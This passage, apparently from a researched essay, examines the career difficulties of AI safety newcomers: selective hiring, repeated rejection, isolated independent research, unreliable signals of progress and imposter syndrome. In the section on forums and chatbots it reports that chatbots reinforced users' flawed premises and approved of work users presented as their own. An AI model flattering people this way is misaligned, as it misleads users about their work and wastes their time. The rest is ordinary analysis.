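A better test would be to fill a few of a fellowship's places by lottery from applicants just below the cut-off, then ask assessors who didn't know about the lottery to judge everyone's work. If the lottery winners did clearly worse, strict selection would be justified. If they did about as well, the programme would be rejecting people for no good reason. Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so some could try this without taking a place from anyone else.

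An employer could hide the names of past programmes and referees from half of its reviewers. Both sides would expect more outsiders to reach the work test as a result, but the critics would expect more of them to pass, while the employers would expect few to. Organisations could also publish how many candidates passed the work test for each vacancy that stayed open for months. If nobody passed, that would suggest a real shortage, whereas ten passes would suggest the employer was too cautious.

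The employers' case seems strongest for junior research posts, where the lack of supervisors does limit hiring. It is weaker for operations and communications, where experienced applicants need less supervision and where several people involved in hiring admitted they had trouble judging careers outside the field.

### Rejection from work that feels like a duty

Applicants can easily put one rejection down to bad luck or a strong rival, but repeated rejection is harder to explain away, especially without feedback, because the applicant is the only obvious thing the applications have in common. By the tenth rejection, an email that gives no reasons can seem to confirm that they aren't good enough.

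Many people in AI safety have more than a career at stake. The professionals interviewed in 2026 wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and some felt a responsibility that had grown stronger since they became parents. For someone who feels obliged to help prevent a disaster, other work may solve the money problem but leave them feeling that they have let people down, so giving up seems wrong even though carrying on means more rejections.

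The researcher who later ran hiring expected to find a position easily in 2022. He was doing a PhD in machine learning, had read widely about AI safety and kept hearing that the field needed people. To prepare for interviews, he worked out what he would research at each organisation and began to picture himself there. After each rejection, he had to give up that idea and imagine himself at the next employer. He understood that other candidates were better but was disappointed every time.

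His account also shows how a sense of duty can soften a rejection. He often found out who had got the job, and could see that the organisation had chosen well. If what matters most is that somebody does the work, it is good news that a better candidate is doing it. But only applicants who know who was hired can take this comfort. The comfort is also hard to reconcile with the message that the field is desperately short of people, which suggests that the rejected applicant's help is going to waste.

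A younger applicant had finished a selective fellowship for people who hadn't yet started university, and assumed the next step would be fairly easy. Instead he spent six months "floundering" while one fellowship after another rejected him. He later wrote about a "chosen few" who have the privilege of working on what may be the most important problem in history. A reader replied that beginners normally try less competitive, unpaid programmes first while continuing their studies. Nobody had told him this, and he had seen a normal start as a personal failure.

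Another newcomer found the silence at least as hard as the rejections. At 38, after a varied career in technology and coaching, she applied to several AI companies, research organisations and fellowships. Most said no and some never answered. She posted her application essays online, but her usual readers offered only encouragement, and she wondered whether she was making "a complete fool" of herself. Then she shared her ideas on AI forums, where strangers challenged them, and she loved it. She was still being rejected, but she found that each failed application had made her thinking clearer.

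These people chose to tell their stories, and none of them describes a measured change in mental health. It is a reasonable inference that a sense of duty makes repeated rejection worse for people who see no other way to help. After six months, Marais was still hopeful of finding paid work but worried that few others would get that far.

Seven of the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 felt they could no longer keep investing in the move. One person described the field as having "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five interviewees had focused on building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three more were considering it. Some found they could start contributing only after they stopped applying.

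## Working without colleagues, supervision or feedback

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* is a late-2025 argument for contributing to AI safety without waiting for a job or fellowship. Its author spent about seven months mainly on applications, then began offering specific help to existing projects. The advice is only for people who have savings and can motivate themselves, because working outside an institution means going without outside motivation as well as a salary.

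Employers, universities and fellowships usually give a researcher daily contact with other people, a supervisor who can tell when a project is going wrong, and peers who know the subject well enough to judge the results. The lack of each causes a different kind of problem.

### Daily company

A researcher working at home has to keep up a routine without an office to get to by a certain time or people around who might notice if they stop making progress. They can lose the routine so gradually that months pass before they realise.

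In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a software developer in Kagoshima writes that he had funding for much of 2019 but only noticed at the end of that year how much time he was wasting. He soon got the problem under control, but by then his money had almost run out. He put more weight on his gaps in mathematics and machine learning than on the wasted time, so he might not have succeeded even with a better routine.

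A facilitator of BlueDot's technical AI safety course thinks that people who get stuck on a solo project can easily become depressed and abandon it. In a team, the others expect something by the next call and can help with whatever isn't working.

Independent researchers have tried various substitutes for colleagues, supervision and feedback. In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) recommended planning from the start to publish a post about the project, even if only to report that nothing worked. Long, a philosopher who studies consciousness and AI, worked on one paper with his co-authors only during video calls, which left no chance to procrastinate. Another researcher imagined a team of an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, and wrote notes of their meetings.

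Some independent researchers are happy working alone. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* calls the life "fantastic" because the researcher can work every day on whatever seems most interesting. But the trial lasted only two months, which is probably too short for a routine to break down.

### A supervisor who corrects course

Hobbhahn had been doing independent research alongside a PhD for about a year when he described how a typical grant-funded project goes. Someone proposes an idea that sounds plausible to a funder, gets the grant and makes some progress. Then they hit obstacles and narrow the project. The narrower version is still too ambitious, so they settle for a small part of the original question. Near the end of the grant, they publish what they have, get some encouraging comments, and move on dissatisfied.

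A supervisor might see in the first month that a research question is too big, or tell the researcher to drop it once the obstacles prove serious. Independent researchers have to decide for themselves when to drop a question, and Hobbhahn thought people often do so too late.

Regular meetings limit how long a mistake can last. Suppose a mentor meets a researcher every *T* weeks and has a probability *q* of spotting a serious flaw at each meeting. If the flaw is equally likely to arise at any point between two meetings, then

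average delay before someone spots the flaw = *T* × (1/*q* − ½)

In a simple model, a researcher loses less time to a flaw in their work if a mediocre mentor checks it every week than if an excellent reader checks it once at the end. A mentor with a one in four chance of spotting the flaw at each meeting will take 3.5 weeks on average to find it if they meet weekly, and 14 weeks if they meet every four weeks. A researcher who gets no feedback until the end of a 26-week grant will lose 13 weeks on average, even if the reader is certain to find the flaw.

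Experienced researchers also value frequent contact. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, a guide to studying what happens inside AI models, Nanda (2025) recalls being very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made to the people he supervised. Luisa Rodriguez, who has written reports on nuclear war, told Long that she had often held drafts back until they were better. In her experience, holding back can mean spending a year on something that "would have looked totally different" with early advice. She came to prefer daily check-ins, and sometimes practised with reluctant housemates.

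The Kagoshima developer wished he had had a patient mentor to video call weekly from early 2016. He wanted the mentor to set the structure because he wouldn't have known what a good structure looked like. He thought the mentor should also have told him to study before attempting projects.

Written advice is a poor replacement for a mentor, partly because people make opposite mistakes. Nanda recommends that people starting longer projects work in sprints of one or two weeks and switch to something else after each sprint unless the project looks really promising. But *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, a first-hand account from 2026, describes dropping projects whenever they got difficult and making progress only after committing to one. The Kagoshima developer also regretted jumping between areas. Someone who knew the researcher could tell them whether they were giving up too early or too late.

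Independent researchers can get supervision without an employer. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes leaving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, to do independent research with John Wentworth. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week's worth of material. But she already knew people in the field, and most newcomers can't get hours of a well-known researcher's time.

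### Peers who can judge the work

*Updates on 2024/12/22* (2024) defines a research field as a community that shares a small set of important problems and methods for investigating them. Its members can tell whether a result is new, correct and worth having. A supervisor can do some of this, but one person's knowledge and taste are limited.

*The leaky AI safety pipeline* describes a first AI security paper that its author wrote with one other independent researcher over about eight months. They took two weeks to decide that the idea was feasible, four months to build and test it, and four months to write it up. The author expected a 70% chance of rejection, but a workshop accepted the paper. An earlier economics paper, which the author had thought had a 65% chance of acceptance, failed. These forecasts illustrate how hard it is to assess one's own work without experienced readers, though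 two are too few to measure anyone's judgement.

The same author calls peer review "basically free mentorship" because reviewers point out technical flaws that other readers miss. But reviewers usually see a paper only after the experiments are finished, so if the basic design is wrong, the authors may find out months too late.

Peers also know about unpublished work. *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* is by someone with a background in policy who chose a question about AI and biosecurity from a published list. They had defined the project, mapped the relevant regulations and talked to several experts when they learned that someone at an organisation was already working on almost the same topic, so they dropped the project. None of the experts had known about the other work. Being at an institution would therefore have helped only if it was that organisation or had close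 contacts with it.

*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* warns that a group at Google or OpenAI may run similar experiments and make an independent technical researcher's work outdated within weeks. It recommends that people with few resources choose small, feasible questions.

Beginners find it difficult to get early opinions on their ideas. The governance author pointed out that fellowships often want to see previous work, which is hard to produce without the mentorship that a fellowship provides. A more established researcher replied that most project ideas from juniors were too vague to judge and that juniors had usually spent less than half an hour on them. The researcher suggested spending a couple of hours on the literature and a detailed plan before asking. Hobbhahn similarly recommended writing a document of two or three pages and simply asking a senior reader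 whether the project is worthwhile and whether one person can do it.

A collaborator is easier to find than a mentor. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* estimates that explaining one's thinking to a committed collaborator provides about 80% of the correction a mentor normally would. That figure is one person's impression, and it seems too high for two beginners who share a misconception, though even a beginner can notice when an explanation makes no sense.

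For a long time, many of the people best qualified to judge technical work had little interest in alignment. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Even a researcher living near a good computer science department might have found nobody there who took the subject seriously, though this is changing.

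### Forums and chatbots as substitutes

Online forums let people anywhere show their work to specialists. One researcher began by hoping to write helpful comments on other people's posts, then blogged some original ideas that turned out to be bad. The researcher kept an ordinary job throughout, so the mistakes used up evenings and weekends rather than grant money.

Forum readers choose what to read. In reply to Wentworth's 2021 guide to independent research, a 50-year-old independent researcher warned newcomers that good new ideas "may not automatically trigger a lot of interest or feedback" and advised them not to base their self-worth on the forum. The commenter thought LessWrong could be seen as a big tent for every new idea, or as a place where people who prefer certain problems and styles of research gather. If the second is right, a good idea outside those interests may get no response,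 and the person who posted it can't tell whether readers found it wrong, unclear or just not to their taste.

Colleagues have a reason to read a draft even if the topic isn't their favourite. They also see the work in progress, including failed attempts and code, whereas forum readers usually see only a finished post.

New users may not reach any readers. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, LessWrong's staff check a newcomer's first post before it appears and publicly list rejected posts, usually with an explanation. In a standard rejection notice, the staff say that the site gets many AI essays every day and that they don't have time to review them all thoroughly.

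Finding the right chat group can be awkward. Hobbhahn suggested looking for collaborators in a group on the messaging service Slack, but a reader found that the invitation link no longer worked. In another discussion, an independent researcher in London who wanted company and regular feedback had trouble joining a group because its link had also expired.

Chatbots are always available, but they can mislead people who have nobody else to ask. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* reports that its author lost significant time because language models reinforced flawed premises. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025) describes people who become convinced during long conversations with a chatbot that they have made an important discovery. It recommends giving the project to a different model, with memory turned off and without revealing whose work it is, because models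 often approve of work that users present as their own.

AI models have improved greatly since that advice appeared, and current models may find technical errors that most human readers would miss. But the researcher still has to ask for criticism and take it seriously. The 2025 article predicted that many people would take a critical answer straight back to the chatbot that had encouraged them.

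Chatbots have also made it harder to get a scientist's attention, because scientists now receive so many claimed breakthroughs. One reader of the article had been using a chatbot to organise a theory that drew on several disciplines, and felt "crushed and humiliated" when they recognised their own situation in the article. Experts had not replied to their messages, but they didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good. They decided to prepare a paper for peer review, where an expert would have to honestly try to evaluate it.

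### Berkeley, London and everywhere else

A few shared offices bring many of the field's researchers together. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts a visitor's surprise, during a tour of Constellation in Berkeley, at hearing that 15 to 20 safety organisations worked there. The visitor had not expected so many to exist in the whole world. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* presents LISA as a similar centre in London. In such places, a researcher can find out over lunch that someone nearby has already tried an idea.

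LISA's *Testimonials Individual Researchers* suggests that working from its office can change careers. One researcher with a job offer from Anthropic guessed that, without the office, they would have had perhaps a 50% chance of getting into MATS and would probably have needed another six months of independent research. LISA published the testimonials itself, so they presumably come from people who did well there. A desk may also help someone close to getting a job much more than it helps a beginner.

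People who live elsewhere can't always move. The Kagoshima developer, who stayed there for his family, missed the best chances to meet researchers at conferences and summer schools. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes explained in a comment on Hobbhahn's advice that he had worked independently because he didn't want to move to another city and few organisations would hire remote staff. In 2026, someone who had returned to Philadelphia and an ordinary job found it "a bit crazymaking" to think about AI safety outside the San Francisco Bay Area, with so little understanding from the people around them.

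The EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, offers free or low-cost rooms and food to people working on ways to improve the world. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends it for meeting others in AI safety, but in late 2025 the hotel was a few months from running out of money.

Researchers who move to a hub can still feel isolated or lack good supervision. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (August 2026) describes its author's summer at Constellation. The author thinks that being near others makes collaboration easier and an unusual career less lonely, but some residents of the programme felt isolated. Several were also surprised by senior people who communicated poorly or didn't make their expectations clear. These are one person's observations of a single summer, but they fit the idea that a busy office provides company more reliably than guidance.

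The same account suggests a weakness in the feedback at hubs. Many people there work, live and socialise with others in AI safety, and a colleague of the author had picked up the gestures and speech of those around him. People in such close contact may also share mistaken assumptions. Ten readers at the same hub will usually catch more errors than one reader, but perhaps fewer than ten who have never met each other.

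### When a fellowship ends

When a fellowship ends, a fellow can lose their office, mentor and expert readers on the same day. Researchers who have always worked alone have at least had time to find substitutes. Fellows who go home from the Bay Area, where their housemates and friends may all work in AI safety, can also lose most of their social life.

Detailed accounts of the weeks after a fellowship are rare, so it is hard to know how badly this affects people. *Deco's Quick takes* contrasts a training programme with solo study. Deco had years of experience with Swift, a programming language for apps, but was often the weaker partner when participants wrote code in pairs. Deco found that having someone demonstrate an unfamiliar concept was worth twice as much as struggling alone, and that working on the material in isolation "can feel overwhelming". Many former fellows return to something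 like that isolation, though with more skills and contacts.

A ten-week fellowship is often too short to finish a project, so fellows without an extension have to complete the experiments and write the paper after the weekly meetings have stopped, when expert criticism would be most useful.

After a fellowship, someone on a remote extension keeps their mentor but loses daily company, while someone who gets a grant and a desk in a shared office loses the mentor. Some teams might be able to continue together. The governance author mentions fellowships in which a project's leader dropped out and the organisers encouraged the remaining members to carry on. But these teams already had a defined project and a timetable, and it is unclear whether they could have managed without a leader from the start.

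### Does independence make research worse?

Many people in alignment believe that most researchers do worse work alone than in an organisation, partly because of the labour a paper takes. The BlueDot facilitator estimates that a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has three authors who each work 15 to 20 hours a week for about four months, plus a senior scientist who contributes 2 to 5 hours a week. One person with all the team's skills would still need about six months of full-time work to do the same, which would use up a typical grant.

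Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) calls independent research a "band-aid" for a shortage of jobs, and describes working in a team as more productive and more fun. He had just started an organisation, Apollo Research, and admitted this made him biased.

A defender of independence replied to the general belief by arguing that organisations influence what people choose to research. They said that many alignment researchers who joined AI companies ended up making AI more capable instead of safer, and that many academics did the same or pursued prestige. The defender accepted that organisations get more reliable results from the people they hire, and that many independent researchers never make progress. But they thought that most of the best work came from independents or very small groups, and that much of what organisations produced did more harm than good.

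Both sides could be right about the quality of the work. Suppose 100 independent researchers and 100 employees had the following results:

| Result | Independent researchers | Employees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outstanding work | 6 | 3 |
| Useful work | 14 | 67 |
| Little or nothing of value | 80 | 30 |

In this invented example, two thirds of the outstanding work comes from independents, but a typical person does better as an employee. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs might care most about the top row, but a newcomer deciding what to do next year should pay more attention to the bottom row, unless they have good reason to think they are exceptional.

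The defender's examples are also weak evidence for working alone. They included Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which at the time were teams of roughly three or four people. People on such teams have colleagues to talk to every day and someone to read their drafts. Their success supports working in small groups with the freedom to choose their research.

The claim about harm is harder to settle because it depends on which research people consider harmful. If joining a company doubles a researcher's output but half of the new total mainly makes AI more capable, someone who thinks capabilities research is dangerous will count that as a loss, while someone who thinks safety researchers need to work closely with the newest models may count it as a gain.

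Independent researchers face outside pressure too, because they have to please funders. A lack of feedback can also influence their choice of topic. One independent researcher expected people who found it hard to work without feedback to drift towards small-scale interpretability, which has existing tools and examples to follow. If so, working alone could push people towards the same few topics instead of encouraging original ideas.

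Comparing the average independent researcher with the average employee won't show how working alone affects researchers, because the two groups differ from the start. Hobbhahn observed in 2022 that organisations often want to hire anyone with the skills to do good independent research, while people without those skills will probably struggle alone. Independents would therefore do worse on average even if working alone had no effect on anyone. The initial difference in skills may be smaller now that organisations turn away so many capable applicants.

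Other people are independent for reasons that have little to do with ability. Byrnes didn't want to move, and Hobbhahn gave Wentworth as an example of someone whose research agenda didn't fit any existing group. Hobbhahn also thought that people with families or established careers were rarely willing to take the risk, and that women avoided independent research more often than men, though he had only anecdotal evidence for this.

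Memory distorts the comparison further. People who name the best independent work remember the successes, while researchers who failed may have published one unfinished post and left, so independence looks better than it is. But a successful independent researcher may later take a job, and people then credit their work to the employer. Companies also keep some of their research private, so outsiders see neither its failures nor all of its successes.

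Comparing the same people before and after they gained a mentor or a place in a shared office would be more informative, although researchers may get these things because their work is already going well. For now, the case against working alone is stronger than the case against working without an employer. In line with this, the BlueDot facilitator advises beginners to do projects of a week or two alone, but to join a team for anything likely to take more than a month.

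## Not knowing whether the work is making progress

Progress is unclear when researchers lack reliable evidence about whether their work is achieving anything. This is probably worse for isolated researchers, but it also affects people who work alongside a supervisor and colleagues. A mentor may be able to see that an experiment is flawed without knowing whether a sound version would help make AI safe.

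### Three different questions

Someone who wonders "am I getting anywhere?" may be asking whether the field is solving its problem, whether their current project is any good, or whether they are becoming a better researcher. They can know the answer to one of these without knowing the others.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth imagines two newcomers on short grants or fellowships. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. He has some small results, feels he is making progress, and continues.

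Alice knows that her project failed and that she learned a lot from it. Bob's project produced something, but he doesn't know whether it matters. Wentworth thinks it doesn't, because it avoids the hard part of the problem. A later reviewer of the essay thought that much of what Wentworth dismisses this way is a sensible choice of problems that people can solve.

Experts also disagree about the field as a whole. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from early 2026, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thought current methods would be enough. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. *How hard a problem is alignment* guesses that the work is 10 to 20% done. And tsvibt, in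 *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), thinks nobody is even close to knowing how to look for a solution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most mental work.)

Junior researchers who are doing good work and improving may still feel unnecessary if they believe Garriga-Alonso, or hopeless if they believe tsvibt.

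### What a published paper shows

Acceptance by a conference shows that a few reviewers found a project sound and interesting. NeurIPS organisers have twice measured how much acceptance depends on luck by sending some submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021. Two committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

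The 23% makes acceptance look more reliable than it is, because both committees rejected most papers. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives the number of papers each committee accepted, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

When two committees reviewed the same papers, each accepted only about half of the papers the other had accepted and about 15% of those the other had rejected, so they were more consistent about rejections. The overall acceptance rate was about 23%, which means that either decision is some evidence about a paper, but not much. A large research group can average out the luck over twenty submissions, whereas an independent researcher may have only one.

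Huang, also an independent researcher, estimated the same kind of disagreement at ICLR, another large conference, from 2017 to 2025. Submissions grew roughly 24-fold in that time, but Huang found no clear sign that decisions had become more random.

Two committees can also agree and both be wrong about what matters. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the first NeurIPS experiment, run in 2014, and found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were later cited. Reviewers may still be good at recognising very weak papers, which this comparison leaves out. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because they partly depend on how many people work on a topic. They take years to build up, which is too late to help someone whose grant ends in six months.

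Alignment research doesn't fit neatly into existing venues. *An alignment journal* (2026), a plan for a new journal, says that machine-learning conferences overvalue short-term gains in AI capabilities, while traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. The journal's founders also think that a bare decision to accept or reject wastes most of what the reviewers learned, so they plan to publish a reviewer's assessment alongside each accepted paper. This would give successful authors something more informative to show a funder, but rejected authors would get no public assessment.

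### Votes, mentors and renewals

Forum votes arrive much faster than citations. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, readers vote posts up or down, and a post's karma is roughly the sum of those votes. A commenter on *Forum karma overrates some posts* pointed out that karma measures appeal to the whole audience, so posts that interest only part of it score lower. If 2,000 people read a general post and 5% vote for it, it gets 100 votes. A technical post that only 40 people can follow gets 20, even if half vote for it.

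*Improving on the Karma System* calls karma "a popularity contest". In *rohinmshah's shortform*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah listed examples from both forums to support his view that karma alone is not a strong sign of good reasoning.

A mentor knows the work far better than most voters do, but the mentor's opinion also depends on which research they think is worthwhile. One experienced researcher told people who didn't like the researcher's own work to ignore the researcher's advice on choosing projects. Mentors can also be unsure how much they have helped. After about a decade working on the hardest problems in alignment, tsvibt described having tried to mentor others "with unknown success".

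A renewed grant shows that a funder preferred the work to other applications at the time, and a funder's standards can change, as the LTFF's did in 2023. Wentworth's more basic objection is that funders can see whether a researcher has results much more easily than whether those results matter. If so, renewals mostly reward visible output, and people who choose easy problems will get more renewals.

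Several good signals may also come from one source. For example, a mentor's recommendation can help a researcher win a grant, which pays for a paper, which then impresses the next funder. These three apparent successes all began with the mentor's good opinion.

These signals are each about a piece of work, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the researcher is improving. In *Let's talk about impostor syndrome in AI safety* (2023), Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety, recommends keeping a journal. Someone who keeps one might notice, for example, that they now spot bad statistics in papers they would have trusted a month earlier.

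### Experiments and theory

Some kinds of research give much clearer results than others. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes "normal science", in which data or proofs can settle questions, from conceptual research, in which people have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in the first group. For example, a researcher can train a model to misbehave, then test whether a technique corrects it.

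The researcher may know within weeks whether the technique worked on that model, but not whether it would work on a much more capable system. Several of the experts Transformer spoke to expect that making techniques work on such systems will be the hard part. An experiment can therefore clearly succeed and still leave the researcher unsure whether it helped to solve the problem.

Theorists often don't even get a clear result from a project. They disagree about what a solution would look like, so they can't easily tell whether they are halfway to one. Other people can check a proof, but a correct proof may be irrelevant. tsvibt compares alignment to trying to reach the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current empirical work is like making better naked-eye sketches of the moon, and most mathematical work on the nature of agents is like "mathematicians screwing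 around". That mathematics would eventually lead to calculus, which a moon mission needs, but only after a very long time.

A year without results is also much weaker evidence of failure in theoretical than in experimental work. For example, a theoretical project and an experimental one might each start with a 10% chance of eventual success. Perhaps 90% of theoretical projects that will succeed have nothing to show after a year, compared with 99% of those that will fail, so a year without results lowers the chance of success only to about 9%. For experimental projects, the figures might be 20% and 80%, and a year without results would lower the chance to under 3%.

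In a discussion of Wentworth's essay, one commenter noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up many times. Another replied that such examples suffer from survivorship bias, because many people may be just as obsessed with ideas that lead nowhere. Two years in, it can be hard to tell whether a theorist will ever succeed.

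Theorists may also find it harder to get formal recognition. Riedel, one of the alignment journal's planners, thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish work from fields with less objective criteria, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it.

### Should newcomers start with the hardest part?

*Focus on the Hardest Part First* describes a research plan that succeeds only if the researcher solves problems A, B and C. If C turns out to be impossible, any time spent on A and B is wasted, so the researcher should begin with C. Wentworth gives similar advice in *Principles for alignment agency projects* (2022), and says it can save people several years.

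A made-up example shows why it is attractive to start with the problem least likely to be solvable. A project requires solving problems A, B and C. A and B each have a 90% chance of being solvable, C has a 10% chance, each takes six months to attempt, and the researcher stops at the first failure. The chance of solving all three is 8.1% in any order, but the work takes about 16 months on average when the researcher starts with A and B, and about 7 months when they start with C.

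By the same numbers, a researcher on a six-month grant has a reason to start with A. They would have a 90% chance of a result to show when the grant ends, compared with 10% if they started with C. A newcomer who follows advice that saves the field time can therefore lose their funding.

One newcomer, who had just started an alignment programme, wrote a self-described rant about advice of this kind. They had come to believe that they should work out how to align a superintelligence from scratch, and as a result they did nothing, or something only loosely related. They thought that praising people for working everything out alone discourages them from reading earlier research, and that scorning projects that reliably lead to a paper discourages them from choosing a manageable project. They also thought that telling people to begin with the hardest part discourages them from learning from simpler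 versions of the problem.

The newcomer changed their mind after seeing that alignment researchers mostly build on earlier results and make modest improvements. They said they were describing how the advice had affected them, not what the people giving it had meant.

tsvibt, who gives the best defence of the advice, acknowledges that people who work on the hardest problems will on average get less funding, less mentorship and fewer positions, because it is difficult for others to see what they are doing. tsvibt suggests balancing this work with some that others recognise more easily and keeping a way out, and warns that the guide isn't for people who mainly want a job. In tsvibt's view, people who don't want to accept these disadvantages should say so, which is much healthier than taking a job in a related area and pretending that it addresses the hard part.

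This deals with the complaint about project size better than the one about scholarship. tsvibt tells readers to study what others have learned, but also suggests reading little beyond Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, because the field hasn't yet stated its problems well. A beginner could easily take this as permission to skip the literature.

A reader of *Focus on the hardest part first* replied that solving easier versions of a problem gives people the tools and intuition for the hard one. A reader of Wentworth's *Principles* asked what happens if the hard part is impossible. A newcomer who fails at the hard part won't know whether it is impossible or they weren't good enough to solve it, so they may not learn what starting there was supposed to teach them quickly.

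The advice makes most sense for people with a long runway and enough experience to interpret a failure. Others could still start by identifying the hardest part of the problem, which takes much less time than solving it, and then choose a small project that has some bearing on it.

### Needing funding to earn funding

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described a circular problem in which employers and funders want people with proven skills, but somebody has to pay for the time it takes to acquire them. The contributor asked how anyone was supposed to become good enough for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before being hired there. By the time people know enough to win a grant, they have studied for a long time without pay, usually alongside a job or a degree.

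The contributor was taking financial risks in the hope of becoming secure enough to work on alignment full-time. They worried that more cautious people, whose caution would be useful in alignment, might spend years saving up or decide they weren't good enough.

Someone replied that competent people with no experience could very easily get funding to learn, and called this a strength of the field. The contributor was delighted and partly persuaded. Whether the reply holds depends on the year, since the LTFF's acceptance rate later fell by almost half. Career-development grants and fellowships do break the circle for the people who get them.

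The circle also makes it hard for newcomers to judge their own ability. A funded fellow working full-time does about 1,040 hours of research in six months. Someone who can spare ten hours a week around a job needs two years to do as much. If the two start together and the part-time researcher compares their progress after six months, they will have worked a quarter of the hours and could easily mistake that difference for one in talent. A funder who looks only at their results could make the same mistake.

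### Imposter syndrome and other kinds of doubt

People with imposter syndrome doubt their ability despite good evidence of it, and often believe they have fooled everyone else. Ivanov gives the example of Ezra, who has a master's degree in public policy and a fellowship at a major AI governance organisation. Most of the other fellows went to universities like Harvard or Cambridge. In his first meeting, Ezra has ideas but keeps quiet. He has to research AI regulation in China, which is new to him, but is afraid to ask his supervisor questions. He works 80 hours a week and triple-checks everything. When his supervisor says "Good job", he assumes it is only politeness.

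In another article, Ivanov calls a graduate "Ezra" who researched AI models at university and was rejected by every organisation. These accounts are therefore illustrations with altered details, based on a therapist's impressions, and not records of particular patients.

The first Ezra's habits make his doubts harder to correct. He gets less feedback because he hides his questions, and he can put any success down to the long hours. A researcher on nuclear war, who had secretly overworked for the same reason, noticed in therapy that each new success had made her more ashamed, because she thought she was fooling more people.

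The second Ezra may not have imposter syndrome. Rejections in such a crowded market are weak evidence of ability, so he has little basis for judging his own. One reader who identified with him had heard from various sources that they might not be suited to top-level alignment research. The reader could see that their understanding of the problem was improving, though more slowly than other people's, but didn't know whether it would ever be enough.

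Some doubt is justified. In *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), Wentworth argues that most people who feel like impostors are right, because they don't understand what works in their field or why. He thinks much professional expertise amounts to live-action role-play (LARP). He contrasts these people with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who can look at a proposal and see which obstacle it will run into. Wentworth advises people who feel like impostors to admit what they don't understand and treat learning as their main job. The developer in Kagoshima was probably right when he concluded that he knew too little mathematics and machine learning.

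Wentworth's standard is very high, though, and he accepts that people who feel like impostors may be no worse than the typical person in their field. A fellow can understand much less than Bengio and still deserve their place.

Recording predictions can help tell the two apart. One person with mild imposter syndrome writes down their chances before each round of a job application. Someone who gives themselves a 10% chance on ten occasions and succeeds five times is almost certainly too pessimistic, because if their estimates were right, the chance of doing that well would be only about 1 in 600. If they succeed once, their estimates were about right.

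This works only if there is a result to check. Another of Ivanov's cases is Francesca, a computer scientist who finds the arguments about AI risk convincing but knows that many leading scientists don't. She sometimes wonders whether she is overreacting. A theorist two years into a project may be just as unsure whether it will ever lead anywhere. The evidence that would settle either question doesn't exist yet, so neither person is ignoring good evidence, as the first Ezra is, and telling them they are doing fine would be a guess.

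### When AI writes the code

Newcomers now have another reason to wonder how much they are contributing, because AI systems can do most of their programming. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises people who have 30 hours to complete a small project. Its author felt "guilty and anxious", as if cheating, when they first asked a language model to write code for them. They now recommend leaving all the coding to AI and using the time saved to develop research taste, which means choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing and learning from surprising results.

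This could make progress clearer, since someone who can set up an experiment in minutes gets many more results to learn from. Osmani (2026), writing about software in general in *Earning taste and judgment*, sees a drawback. He says he gained almost all of his judgement from thousands of routine tasks and bug fixes. AI agents now do that work, so junior developers have to build their judgement deliberately.

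BlueDot tells newcomers to question the model about the code it writes until they are confident the code does what they intended. But newcomers may not know which questions to ask and can become confident too soon.

AI assistance also makes a finished project weaker evidence of what a newcomer can do. They might produce a better paper with AI than they could have written alone and still not know whether they have become a better researcher. They can check whether they are getting better at predicting how their experiments will turn out, if they write down their predictions before asking the AI.

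## How much distress there is, and what causes it

Insecure funding, repeated rejection, isolation and unclear progress could all make AI safety researchers unhappy, but most of the data on how they feel comes from one small survey.

### Greenberg's survey

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people who work on problems such as existential risk, AI safety and animal welfare. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports about 80 respondents. In the full interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenberg says that 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out.

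The respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Greenberg gave them a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in their work:

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% |
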